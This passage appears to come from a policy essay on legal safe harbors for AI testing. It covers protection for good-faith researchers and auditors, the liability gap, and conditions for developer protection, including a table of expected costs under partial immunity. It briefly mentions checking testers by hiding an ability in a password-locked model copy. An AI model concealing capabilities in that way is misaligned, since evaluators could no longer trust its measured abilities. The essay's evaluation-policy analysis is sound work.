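In 2024, a group led by Shayne Longpre of MIT asked AI companies to commit to not suing researchers who tested models in good faith and followed the usual rules for disclosing security flaws. The group also asked them to commit to not suspending these researchers' accounts. Companies could do this by letting independent reviewers, such as universities, approve researchers in advance. In 2022, the Justice Department had already told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal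 hacking law, but that policy doesn't stop a company from suing or closing an account.

Brundage and colleagues would extend this protection to professional auditors. Audit firms are usually much smaller than the developers they examine, and a developer might sue if an honest but critical report hurt its share price. Fearing this, auditors might refuse to examine the most dangerous systems, where their work matters most. The proposal would protect auditors and researchers who disclose findings responsibly, don't misuse confidential information and otherwise obey the law. If challenged later, they would have to show that they had met these conditions. Developers could offer much of this protection by contract without waiting for legislation.

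The proposal also warns against a "liability gap," in which neither the developer nor the auditor has to pay for harm that the audit covered. If one law protected any developer that passed an audit and another protected the auditor, victims would have nobody to sue, and neither company would have much reason to look closely. One way to reduce this danger is to treat lawsuits by the auditor's clients differently from lawsuits by victims. An auditor needs protection from a client that dislikes its findings, but protecting it from the victims of a careless audit is harder to justify.

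A safe harbor for outsiders doesn't reduce what the developer owes, so it avoids the main objection to safe harbors for developers. Like government testing, it gives developers a reason to search for dangerous capabilities before someone else does. In Europe, an outsider's published test could also end the development-risk defense for a model the developer still hosts.

Criminals may claim the protection by posing as researchers, which is why the proposals require disclosure and responsible conduct. Developers may offer access on terms that keep researchers quiet, for example by treating any publication as irresponsible. A rule allowing publication after a fixed period, as is common for software flaws, would limit this.

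### Choosing the conditions

A law that protected developers who search for dangerous capabilities would have to define a search that a court could recognize and a developer couldn't easily fake. Several conditions could help, and most work better together.

Requiring **open-ended testing** most directly addresses the weakness of fixed lists, because it rewards developers for looking for abilities that nobody has named. It is also easy to fake. If the law requires 1,000 hours of exploration, a developer can assign its least experienced staff, or steer its best staff away from anything worrying. A regulator could check by hiding an ability in a copy of the model, as researchers did with password-locked models, and seeing whether the testers find it. That would measure the testers' skill better than counting hours, though a planted ability may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

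A safe harbor could protect a developer only for the risks it tested. A developer that tested for hacking but not for biological weapons would then be protected only for hacking. This would give developers a reason to test widely, but they could respond with a quick, shallow test in every category. Lawyers would also argue about how broad each category was. For example, a developer that had tested whether its model could find software flaws would say that this counted as testing for computer worms.

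Colorado's version put the burden of proof on the developer. If the developer has to prove that its search was good enough, missing records count against it, whereas in an ordinary negligence case they count against the hospital suing it. Developers would document their tests more carefully, but they would also choose what to document, and might discuss their worst suspicions only in conversation. Requiring them to log tests automatically as they ran would make it harder to be selective.

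Protection should require prompt reporting and repair, because otherwise a developer could earn it by running a test and ignoring the result. The EPA's deadlines of 21 and 60 days are a reasonable starting point, but they begin when the company discovers the violation, and a developer could delay that moment by calling a result preliminary or canceling a follow-up test that would make it official. The deadlines should therefore run from when the developer first has good reason to suspect the capability. The EPA's exclusion for serious dangers would also need to change, because those are the dangers a developer most needs to report. Developers can't recall open-weight models, so the condition should apply to those models before release.

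Independent testers have less reason than the developer to avoid bad news, and a court may trust their results more. But as with Ball's private certifiers, a developer may choose the most lenient ones. It can also limit the testers' access or give them one week for work that needs six weeks. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and use standard contracts that stop developers from shopping for a favorable result. A regulator could go further and assign the testers itself.

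If legal protection never expired, a developer could keep it without testing for new risks. If it expired after, say, six months, the developer would have to look again, but could cheat by rerunning the old test. Brundage and colleagues suggest a more exact approach for audits, in which each finding comes with its assumptions and is withdrawn when they no longer hold. For instance, an audit that assumed attackers would use no more than a certain amount of computation would lapse once larger computing budgets became common. Someone other than the developer would have to decide when that had happened.

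**Reduced damages instead of immunity.** A developer that had searched could pay part of the damages instead of none. This does more than any of the other conditions to prevent fake testing, as the earlier example shows. Suppose a court can't distinguish a serious $2 million test from a sham that costs $200,000 and finds nothing. An untested developer pays in full, while one that ran any test, and added the $30 million safeguard if it found the capability, gets the protection. The developer's expected costs are then as follows:

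| What the developer does | Full immunity | Pays 10% of damages | Pays 50% of damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | $20m | $20m | $20m |
| Sham test | $0.2m | $2.2m | $10.2m |
| Serious test that finds the capability half the time | $2.75m | $3.75m | $7.75m |
| Serious test that always finds it | $3.5m | $3.5m | $3.5m |

The sham test is the cheapest choice for a developer with full immunity or one that pays 10 percent of the damages. The best test becomes the cheapest at 16.5 percent and still is at 50 percent, even though the court can't tell it from the sham. A partial discount can therefore reward developers for testing and still leave them with a reason to test well, which may also be why limited immunity did better than sweeping immunity in Guerrero and Innes's study.

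A developer could try to exploit the discount by moving a risky model into a subsidiary with few assets. To prevent this, lawmakers could require insurance or make the parent company responsible.

Like immunity, the discount works only if developers who don't test their models face real liability. Where they face little or none, legislators would also have to increase liability for untested models, much as Pfaff and Sanchirico would raise the fine for a firm that hadn't looked.
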